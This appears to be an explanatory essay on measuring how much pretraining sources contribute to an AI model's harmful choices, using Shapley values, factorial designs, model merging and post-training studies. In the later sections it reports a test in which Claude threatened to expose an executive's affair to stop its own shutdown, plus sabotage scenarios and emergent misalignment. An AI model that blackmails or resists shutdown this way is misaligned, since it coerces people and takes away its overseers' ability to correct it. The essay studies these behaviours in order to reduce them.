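Often the causes have no natural order. Eide and Gefeller's second measure, the average attributable fraction, is the mean of a cause's sequential fractions over every possible order. In the cancer example, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases if we remove it first and 3 if we remove it second, an average of 6, or 50%. Alcohol gets 42%, and the two fractions now add up to the joint 92%.

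### The Shapley value

The average fraction is an application of the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the players are the sources, and the payoff of a group is how far the behaviour rate rises when the corpus contains only that group. Let R(S) be the rate when the corpus contains only the set S of the n sources. The Shapley value of source i is

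φᵢ = Σ [r! (n − 1 − r)! / n!] × [R(S with i) − R(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other sources, and r is the number of sources in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i. Dividing φᵢ by the rate with all sources gives the average attributable fraction. Adding sources one by one gives the same average as removing them, because every order also appears in reverse.

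*Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies* (Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues, 2016) uses these weights to reduce computation. A source's sequential share depends on which sources have already been removed, but not on the order of their removal, so ten sources require calculations for 1,024 combinations instead of about 3.6 million orders.

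The Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions: the values add up to the total, sources with interchangeable effects get equal values, a source that never makes a difference gets zero, and the values for separate outcomes can be added together. Epidemiologists have used it to study heart attacks. In a 1997 analysis by Land and Gefeller, reported in Kargin's *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* (2003), the heart attack rate was 77% lower among people with none of four risk factors than in the whole population. The division assigned 41 of those percentage points to LDL cholesterol, 21 to smoking, and 8 and 7 to two other types of cholesterol.

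### A fair division is not a forecast

In both invented cases, a source contributes 2 points in one order and 18 in the other, for an average of 10. Each source therefore gets 10/30, or 33%. This divides the joint 67% fairly, but it does not predict the effect of removing one source. Removing one would reduce harmful choices by 60% if the sources need each other and by 7% if they are duplicates.

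Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, show how general this problem is. If we know the rate with none of n sources, the other 2ⁿ − 1 combinations could each have a different rate, but there are only n Shapley values. With ten sources, 1,023 rates are reduced to ten numbers, so many different sets of rates produce the same values. Tian and colleagues use this to explain why choosing the training examples with the highest Shapley values sometimes works no better than choosing at random. Several high-scoring examples may all help with the same thing, so once a developer has chosen one, the others add little.

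To fix this, they calculate Shapley values for each test question separately, then combine them with a formula that gives less credit for help with a question the more the chosen data already covers it. They argue that the other data can change whether a training example affects a question, but usually not whether the effect is helpful or harmful. This is less plausible for a model's harmful choices if the same story can encourage a behaviour in one corpus and discourage it in another.

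Kargin proposes reporting how much a player's contribution varies across orders. In the invented cases, the contributions of 60% and 7% have a standard deviation of about 27 points around the average of 33%. This figure is useful for showing that the contribution depends on the order, but it is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it to tell whether removing one source would change the behaviour a lot or very little. It also isn't a margin of error, because it would remain even if we knew every rate exactly.

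The division also depends on how the researcher defines the sources. Suppose two forums duplicate each other perfectly, so that either one alone produces the full rise of 20 points. Each gets a share of 33%. If each half of the first forum is also enough to produce the full rise, and the researcher counts the halves as separate sources, the three sources get 22% each. The first forum's total rises to 44%, although the training data has not changed. Anyone who uses such shares to divide blame or compensation therefore needs to settle the list of sources first.

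### Data Shapley

Data Shapley applies the Shapley value to training data, usually with a model's accuracy on test questions as the payoff. The payoff can also be the model's behaviour, as in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), where the players are sets of preference data from post-training.

The main obstacle is cost. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which studies how languages in a pretraining corpus help one another, notes that exact values for K languages would require pretraining 2ᴷ − 1 models. At the $35,000 per run that Tice and colleagues report, training a model on every combination of ten sources would cost about $36 million.

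Sampling can reduce the computation needed. According to *Fast-DataShapley* (2025), the original Data Shapley method draws random orders, adds the data piece by piece, and stops when further additions make a negligible difference, treating the remaining contributions as zero. This works well for measuring accuracy, because later data usually adds less. But if a behaviour needs two sources together, everything added before the second source may appear to do nothing, and the method could stop before adding that source and miss its large effect. Sampling also still takes many runs. Ferguson and colleagues (2020) suggest averaging over at least 1,000 orders, which is practical with a statistical model of stroke patients but not when each step means pretraining a language model.

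Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by dividing up the effect of each training step. For one step, the payoff of a group of examples is how much the loss on a test text would change if only those examples updated the parameters. When a step is small, the change is nearly a sum of separate contributions, so the value of a training example z for a test text v is approximately

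−Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, v) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

The sum runs over the steps t that use z, where wₜ is the parameters before the step, ηₜ is the learning rate, and ℓ is the loss. A negative value means that z made the model better at predicting v. For GPT-2, this approximation to the loss change in a step was generally within 10% of the true value, and a version that includes interactions between examples in the same step was within 4%. With enough memory, the simpler version takes no longer than ordinary training.

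The values add up to the approximate change in loss over the whole run, and they can be used to find text worth removing. Wang and colleagues found that about 16% of the Pile, a widely used corpus, had values indicating that it harmed the model's predictions, and that training was faster without it. They also found that general text contributed most early in training, while text related to the test became more important later.

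However, these values describe only the run that took place. Every gradient in the formula comes from a model trained on all the sources, so the values don't estimate how a model would have developed without one of them. If two forums carry the same stories, the one that appears earlier in training will probably get more credit, because the model has less left to learn by the time it reaches the other. Wang and colleagues show that the simple version is equivalent to an older influence score. In Isonuma and Titov's tests, a rougher form of that score correlated only weakly to moderately with the effects of real removals.

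The researcher also needs the test text before training begins, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. The method therefore does not work for behaviours that developers discover only in the finished model, unless they repeat the training run.

### Factorial designs

For two sources, four models, one for each combination of the sources, are enough to measure everything in the table of invented cases. Statisticians call this a factorial design. *ClinText-SP and RigoBERTa Clinical* (2025) used one for a Spanish medical language model, comparing a baseline with versions trained further on case reports from journals, texts from research competitions, or both. The version trained on both did best overall, so neither source fully duplicated the other.

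Tice and colleagues' experiment contains a factorial design for harmful choices:

| | Ordinary AI text included | Ordinary AI text filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Without documents about well-behaved AI | 44.7% | 30.9% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9.2% | 4.2% |

The ordinary AI text raises the rate of the behaviour by 13.8 percentage points without the documents about well-behaved AI and by 5.0 points with them. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 9.4 points, and the documents' Shapley value is −31.1 points. Dividing these values by the 9.2% rate of the model trained on both sources gives shares of 102% and −338%. When one source strongly reduces a behaviour, effects are clearer in points than as shares.

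The difference between 13.8 and 5.0 is an interaction of −8.8 points. It is harder to measure than either effect because it combines the chance variation of four runs instead of two. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of two points, the interaction's 95% margin of error is 7.8 points, compared with 5.5 for a single effect. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a single effect would take twice as many runs of each model.

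A full factorial design for eight sources needs 256 models. Researchers can instead train a carefully chosen 16 of them, which is enough to estimate each source's average effect if interactions among three or more sources are negligible. But 16 models aren't enough to separate the interactions between every pair of sources, so an apparent interaction between a forum and some news sites might come from two other sources.

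Many developers test one source at a time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes small trial runs for choosing midtraining data, in which half of the data comes from the mixture used in an earlier large run and half from the new source. This takes only one run per new source, but it tests a small dataset at a much larger dose than it would have in the final mixture. It also can't show how two new sources affect each other.

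### Regression over random combinations

Another approach is to train models on random combinations of sources and fit an equation that predicts the behaviour rate from which sources each corpus contained. Matlin and colleagues cite 2022 work by Ilyas and colleagues on such predictions, which researchers call datamodels. The simplest equation gives each source one coefficient:

R = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

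where x₁ is 1 if the corpus includes the first source and 0 if it doesn't. Fitting this to all four rates in either invented case gives 10 points for each source, the same as the Shapley value, and so the same wrong forecast for removing one. A term for the pair solves the problem:

- Sources that need each other: R = 10 + 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 16x₁x₂
- Sources that duplicate each other: R = 10 + 18x₁ + 18x₂ − 16x₁x₂

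For ten sources, an equation with a term for every pair has 56 coefficients, so fitting it requires at least 56 models instead of 1,024, plus more to average out differences between runs. The researcher should also keep some models out of the fit and check whether the equation predicts their rates.

### Merging models trained on separate parts

Merging models can reduce the number of training runs much further. The researcher trains one model on each source, all from the same starting model, and averages their parameters to approximate a model trained on several sources. The researcher can then test any combination of sources by computing a new average, without further training.

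*Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (Na, Magnusson and colleagues, 2024) tested this on academic papers and Wikipedia. The researchers started with a model of 130 million parameters trained on 42 billion tokens, trained copies of it on separate parts of the data, and merged the copies. On text from other domains, the perplexity of the merged models correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with that of models trained on the combined data. Small merged models also predicted the ranking of models with 1.1 billion parameters fairly well (correlation 0.93). Testing all 231 pairs of academic fields would take about 640 processor-hours with merging and 2,688 with ordinary training.

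But Na and colleagues only compared mixtures with the same number of parts. Estimating a share requires predicting the difference between a mixture of three sources and a mixture of two, and they didn't test whether merging can do that. *MergeMix* (2026) also says that earlier merging studies of this kind looked at which data to include, not in what proportions.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, did vary the proportions. Their method, DeMix, merges seven models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on a mixture of general text and one candidate dataset. To check it, they trained 96 models on randomly chosen mixtures, with 50 billion tokens each. The merged models' rankings of the mixtures had an average correlation of 0.81 with the rankings from these 96 models, and DeMix used about 212 billion training tokens in total. Training separate models of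 the same kind on 112 mixtures, with 2 billion tokens each, took a similar total but reached a correlation of only 0.53. This approach needed 1,344 billion tokens to do as well as DeMix.

Rankings were less accurate among the best quarter of mixtures, where the correlation was 0.59, partly because those mixtures differ less. Errors in the absolute scores are a bigger concern for estimating shares. The merged models matched the real ones on general tests but reached only 81% of the real models' scores on code and 68% on mathematics. This would not affect a share if every mixture lost the same proportion of its score, but the loss may well depend on how much mathematical text a mixture contains.

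DeMix relies on each dataset changing the parameters only slightly, so that the changes from separate training runs roughly add up to the change from training on everything together. That assumption is doubtful when one source's effect depends on another. If stories about AI systems affect a model differently once it has learned that it is an AI system, a copy trained only on the stories never undergoes that change, and averaging it with other copies can't produce the change. Neither study measured an unwanted behaviour. Both started from a model that had already been trained substantially, so their results don't cover sources that shape a model from the beginning.

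*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) avoids the approximation by building a system from which sources can be removed. It trains several image generators on overlapping parts of the data and averages their outputs. Each source goes to a different combination of generators, so dropping every generator trained on a source removes that source completely but leaves every other source in at least one generator. With six generators and three per source, there are 20 combinations, enough for 20 sources. However, the shares apply only to a system built this way, and dropping half the generators also reduces the influence of other sources.

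For a single ordinary model, a useful compromise is to train one model with all the suspected sources, one with none, one with each source removed, and one with each source alone. Ten sources would need 22 models. These models show the effect of removing each source first, while all the others are present, and last, when the others are already gone. If the effect is larger when the source is removed first, the source probably needs others to have its full effect. A larger effect when it is removed last suggests that other sources probably duplicate it. The researcher can then use any remaining runs to test the pairs of sources most likely to be responsible for the difference.

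## Following the share through later training

The shares calculated so far for text about AI apply to base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. Most people use assistants that have had both kinds of training. Post-training can remove a source's effect, hide it from ordinary tests or reverse it, so a share measured in a base model doesn't carry over to the assistant built from it.

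### Effect modification and mediation

An effect modifier changes how large an exposure's effect is. Diet, for example, modifies the effect of the gene for phenylketonuria. For a language model, the post-training recipe can modify the effect of a pretraining source. Let R(s, p) be the behaviour rate after recipe p, where s is 1 for a model trained on the source and 0 for one trained without it. The source's share after that recipe is

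(R(1, p) − R(0, p)) / R(1, p)

The table applies some possible recipes to the earlier invented example, with rates per 100 responses.

| What post-training does | Rate with the source | Rate without it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 36 | 20% |
| Halves both rates | 22.5 | 18 | 20% |
| Lowers both rates by 20 points | 25 | 16 | 36% |
| Brings both rates to the same level | 10 | 10 | 0% |
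| Works better on the model that trained on the source | 10 | 15 | −50% |

Whether a later-training recipe counts as an effect modifier depends on whether the source's effect is measured in percentage points or as a share of the behaviour. If the behaviour's rate is 45% with the source and 36% without it, the effect is 9 points and the share is 20%. A recipe that halves both rates cuts the effect to 4.5 points but leaves the share at 20%. A recipe that lowers both rates by 20 points leaves the effect at 9 points but raises the share to 36%.

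A mediator is something that the exposure changes and that in turn changes the outcome, as when a poor diet raises blood pressure and high blood pressure causes a stroke. The developer's decisions can be a mediator. Suppose a developer sees the 45% rate and responds with intensive safety training, which brings it down to 10%. Without the source, the same training would have brought the rate down to 8%. However, the developer would have seen a starting rate of 36% and chosen lighter training, which would have brought it down to 12%. If we hold the training fixed, the source's share is 20%. If we let the developer respond, it is −20%, because the source led to more intensive safety training. Epidemiologists call the first comparison a controlled direct effect, which we can measure by giving both models identical post-training, and the second a total effect.

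### Text about AI after post-training

Tice and colleagues post-trained all their models the same way, with two passes over 2.15 million example conversations and then about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They didn't use reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action on the questions based on articles and podcasts. The post-trained models also had a system prompt, an instruction placed before each question, that described them as helpful, honest and harmless AI assistants.

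| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Misbehaving-AI documents added throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Misbehaving-AI documents added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Misbehaving-AI documents added after midtraining | 73.5% | 42.6% |
| Well-behaved-AI documents added throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
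| Well-behaved-AI documents added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Well-behaved-AI documents added after midtraining | 0.9% | 9.4% |

The filtered text's share of the harmful choices falls from 31% in the base model to 17% (5.8/33.5) after post-training. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of two points, as assumed earlier, the 95% interval for the 17% is about 1% to 31%. On the textbook questions, the share falls from 45% to 26% (95% interval 9% to 41%). The text about AI therefore probably still had some effect on the finished assistants, but the evidence is weaker than for the base models.

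The system prompt also modifies the effect. When it said only "You are an AI assistant", the rates on the article questions were 41.0% for the unfiltered model and 31.4% for the filtered one, so the share was 23%. When it gave only instructions on how to answer, the share was 12%. The "AI assistant" prompt is the closest to the wording that the base models saw. With that prompt, post-training hardly changed the filtered model, and the gap narrowed because the unfiltered model improved.

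A different training recipe could result in much less of the behaviour. The finished 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 chose the harmful action in 13.3% of the same scenarios under the helpful, honest and harmless prompt. Its pretraining was more than ten times as long, and its post-training included reinforcement learning. Text about AI can therefore account for harmful choices in at most about 13 of every 100 responses from this model.

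For some behaviours, little of the effect survived. On the personality questionnaire mentioned earlier, post-training removed most of the differences between models.

### When post-training reverses the effect

Before post-training, adding documents about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining raised the rate of harmful choices by 6 points, and the share attributable to the documents was 12%. After post-training, the model trained with these documents had a rate 13 points lower than the ordinary model's, so the documents had become protective, with a prevented fraction of 38%. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the models trained on 4chan posts, that a model with more exposure to bad behaviour is easier to train out of it.

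That explanation doesn't apply to the models that received such documents late. Their rates stayed at about 42% after post-training, compared with 33.5% for the ordinary model, so the documents account for about 21% of their harmful choices. Either the timing or the amount of the documents may have changed the sign of the effect. The late versions used about 500 million tokens of these documents, compared with 5.5 billion when the researchers added them throughout. The rate for the model with the larger amount also dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of misbehaving-AI documents hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up that would explain the drop. Chance could also have contributed, because there was only one run per condition.

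Testing only the base model can also exaggerate the benefit of adding text late. Before post-training, documents about well-behaved AI looked ten times as effective when added at the very end (a rate of 0.9%) as when spread throughout (9.2%). Post-training brought both models to about 9%. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.9% to a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which mostly taught the model to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, and the test questions, which were about deception and the pursuit of power.

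### Equal models that diverge

A source's effect can also be invisible at one stage of training and appear at the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from an OLMo 2 model with about a billion parameters, partly trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies of it, each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. All six then went through the same training on example conversations, some of which taught them to refuse harmful requests.

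At this point, the web copy and the safety copy refused harmful requests about equally often. The researchers then trained both on pairs of better and worse answers, chosen mainly for helpfulness. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The difference of 8.2 points had a standard deviation of only 0.9 across three repeats of post-training. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task had a similar effect, lowering the refusal rates by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively.

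If the refusal rate after the first stage had mediated the whole effect of the safety text, two models with equal rates at that stage would have stayed equal. They didn't, so the text must also have changed something that this rate doesn't measure. A researcher who stopped testing after the first stage would have concluded that the safety text had almost no effect on refusal. The benefit was limited, though, because the safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier's scores for harmful output differed at most weakly between the two copies.

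Safety text preserved more refusal when it came last. Lu and colleagues trained models on the same safety text and web text in both orders. Refusal fell by an average of 21 points across three tests when the safety text came second, and by 36 points when it came first. The benefit also shrank as the safety text became a smaller part of training. The same 500 million tokens preserved 9.1 points of refusal when they followed 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points after 504 billion, and 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The 3.0-point and 0.5-point differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

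In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced safety data. This data consisted of harmful web text rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They added it at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and the models saw only safe text until then. Another model saw only safe text throughout.

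With ordinary sampling, models that began receiving safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, both before and after post-training. Among the base models, the one that saw only safe text was the least safe. After further fine-tuning on mathematics problems, starting at 20% worked best. But starting at the beginning of training worked best with a decoding method that drops continuations the model itself predicts are harmful. A later start also means less safety data in total, so the design mixes timing with amount. Sam and colleagues argue that amount alone can't explain the results, because safety didn't rise steadily with it.

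Their results don't contradict the finding that safety text must come last, because every model that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining. Text from an ordinary web source appears throughout the run, so both studies give reason to avoid estimating its share by adding or removing it only at the end. Such an experiment uses less compute, but it estimates only the effect of late exposure.

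### Effects that ordinary tests miss

Post-training can also suppress a behaviour in standard tests while leaving it intact elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that researchers made misaligned by fine-tuning and then trained on increasing amounts of helpful, honest and harmless answers. As the amount increased, misaligned responses became less common in standard tests, but they persisted even at the largest amount when a system prompt set up a coding task. The misalignment here came from fine-tuning data, but post-training could hide a pretraining source's effect in the same way. The test prompts should therefore include some that resemble the source's setting, such as forum discussions if the source is a forum.

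Tice and colleagues looked for hidden effects of pretraining by training their finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The assistants' rates of harmful choices stayed close to their post-training levels. If post-training had only covered up what the models learned in pretraining, those rates might have drifted back towards the base models' rates. The result is therefore some evidence that the smaller shares measured after post-training are real, at least for these questions.

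Some effects of a pretraining source appear only if a later stage of training goes wrong. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow harmful task, such as giving bad medical advice, it can start to misbehave on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses an artificial dataset to test whether this depends on pretraining. Raising the proportion of misaligned responses in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread of misalignment to other areas on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. A pretraining source's share could therefore be zero in the assistant a developer releases but substantial in a version that a customer fine-tunes. However, Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI didn't prevent emergent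 misalignment.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

The most widely reported claim about pretraining's effect on a deployed assistant concerns blackmail. Anthropic's *agentic misalignment* describes a test in which its model Claude read a fictional company's emails. Claude learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon, and it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic found misaligned behaviour in 16 models from several developers in similar tests.

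In May 2026, Anthropic said the original source of Claude's blackmail threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Euronews (2026) summarised this explanation as AI learning from fiction about AI. Anthropic added that post-training at the time made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

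Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give the evidence. They considered three hypotheses:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
2. Other training, such as training for capabilities, had generalised badly.
3. Safety training hadn't covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

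They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models used ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail test the model acts on its own and can send emails.

The third hypothesis involves two causes, the pretraining text and the gap in safety training. If the blackmail needed both, it counts in full towards the share of each, like the hip broken on the icy path. The text can therefore be the original source even if better safety training would have prevented the behaviour.

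In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. The difference is consistent with the idea that safety training had shaped a character called Claude and that the model relied on expectations from pretraining when playing anyone else. It doesn't show which pretraining text those expectations came from.

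Kutasov and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction in which an AI acts according to Claude's constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and then briefly on general conversations. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger collection of such fiction and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

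The reinforcement learning experiment is also evidence against the first two hypotheses, because behaviour improved during the run even in a model without the extra documents. However, the run used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it can't rule out the second hypothesis, which concerns other kinds of training.

### Why a working remedy doesn't measure the cause

The experiments that Kutasov and colleagues report add text or change later training, but none removes the text that portrays AI as evil, so we have no estimate of how often Claude would have resorted to blackmail without it. The new documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, a prevented fraction of 71%, but this doesn't mean that 71% of the blackmail was due to the text that portrays AI as evil.

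Tice and colleagues tested both the remedy and the removal of the suspected cause, so their results show how far apart the two figures can be. The table gives the percentage fall in harmful choices, calculated from the published rates on the article questions.

| Change to the training data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out the AI text | 31% | 17% |
| Add documents about well-behaved AI to the ordinary corpus | 79% | 72% |
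| Add the same documents to the filtered corpus | 86% | 74% |

The remedy worked about as well when the corpus contained very little of the suspected text. Anthropic's documents and stories could likewise have reduced the blackmail regardless of how much of it the text about evil AI had caused.

Another of Anthropic's remedies leads to the same conclusion. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advises users facing ethical dilemmas. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. If a remedy's success measured how much of the misbehaviour a cause accounts for, the lack of such conversations would account for about 95% of it.

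Anthropic's inference about where the behaviour came from is still reasonable. The 16 models had different developers and different post-training, but all of them probably learned from much the same web text. The versions of Claude in these experiments finished pretraining before the company published the blackmail test, so they couldn't have copied it. The stories improved behaviour without mentioning blackmail, which suggests that a model's general expectations about AI characters affect what it does. If stories about kind AI characters can lower the rate, stories about threatening ones could plausibly have raised it. Tice and colleagues' filtering experiment supports this in smaller models, even after post-training. Calling the text the "original source" means that it played a part, which is closer to the etiologic fraction than to the excess fraction, so the claim could be true even if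 removing the text would change little.

The main rival explanation is that the behaviour comes from text about people. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. Many people in novels, films and news reports use a secret to save themselves, and the test includes a secret, a threat and a deadline. A model trained on a corpus with no evil machines in it would still learn how such a story usually continues.

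A control experiment could help separate the explanations. The researchers could train one model on stories about well-behaved AI systems and another on equally long stories about well-behaved people. If the second model improved as much, the portrayal of AI would matter less than the company believes. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't yet know what the stories need to contain. Tice and colleagues had little success with fiction in their smaller models. They used 881 million tokens of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, among other stories. These worked much worse than short documents about AI systems facing the kinds of decision in the test.

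To measure the share itself, a developer would have to pretrain a model without the threatening portrayals, give it the same post-training as Claude, and run the blackmail test. Tice and colleagues' models are too small for that test, so the developer could start with its smallest model that shows the behaviour.

### Villains in web text

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace misbehaviour to pretraining text by looking inside the models. They fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful advice and compared them with copies fine-tuned on good advice. They made the comparison with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. The harmful advice strengthened features related to jailbreaks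 (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features related to refusal and safety.

The researchers then artificially strengthened individual features in models that behaved well. About a fifth of the features they had selected produced misaligned answers, while features chosen at random had almost no effect. In the largest model, strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

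To find the kind of text behind these features, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents from Olmo 3's corpus by how strongly they activated 23 of the features. The top documents included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and angry or sarcastic political posts.

The next experiment tested whether such documents cause misbehaviour. The researchers took up to 1,000 of the top documents for a feature and turned each into the answer to a suitable question, cleaning up the text but keeping its content and tone. Fine-tuning on these didn't reliably make the models misaligned. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Fine-tuning instead on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents produced misalignment rates that reached 10.8%, with only 5% of answers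 incoherent.

Part of that effect came from the synthetic format, since pairs based on random web documents also caused some misalignment. In the largest model, the misalignment rate was 4.0% with those pairs and 10.4% with pairs based on the top documents, so the content of the selected documents accounts for about 62% of the misalignment. In a smaller model, the rates were 3.8% and 6.3%, and the share is about 40%. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content contributes the larger part, which is true of the first model but not the second. Both figures are shares of the misalignment that fine-tuning caused, so they aren't estimates of what the web documents contributed in pretraining.

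The human-written documents could still matter in pretraining, even though they failed in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a finished assistant on 1,000 documents is very different from training a new model on millions, because the assistant has already learned what villains are like and another thousand examples may teach it little. The documents also didn't read like an assistant's answers, which could explain why the models became incoherent. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning makes the assistant take on a character the model learned in pretraining. On that view, the synthetic pairs work because they evoke the character efficiently, and the character itself could still have come from pretraining text.

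This is a claim about mediation, in which pretraining text creates a feature that then produces the behaviour. The experiments with strengthened features support the second step, but the document search doesn't establish the first, because a feature that detects villains will respond to stories about villains regardless of which text the model learned the feature from. The million documents are also a stand-in for the models' own pretraining data, which isn't public.

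Testing the first step requires models trained with and without the text about AI. Vetter and colleagues couldn't afford to train them, but the models released by Tice and colleagues allow a partial test. A researcher could train sparse autoencoders on the filtered and unfiltered models, check whether the features related to misalignment are weaker in the filtered one, and then fine-tune both models on the same harmful advice. If the features were equally strong in both, text about AI probably wouldn't be their main source, and stories about human villains would be the next thing to filter.
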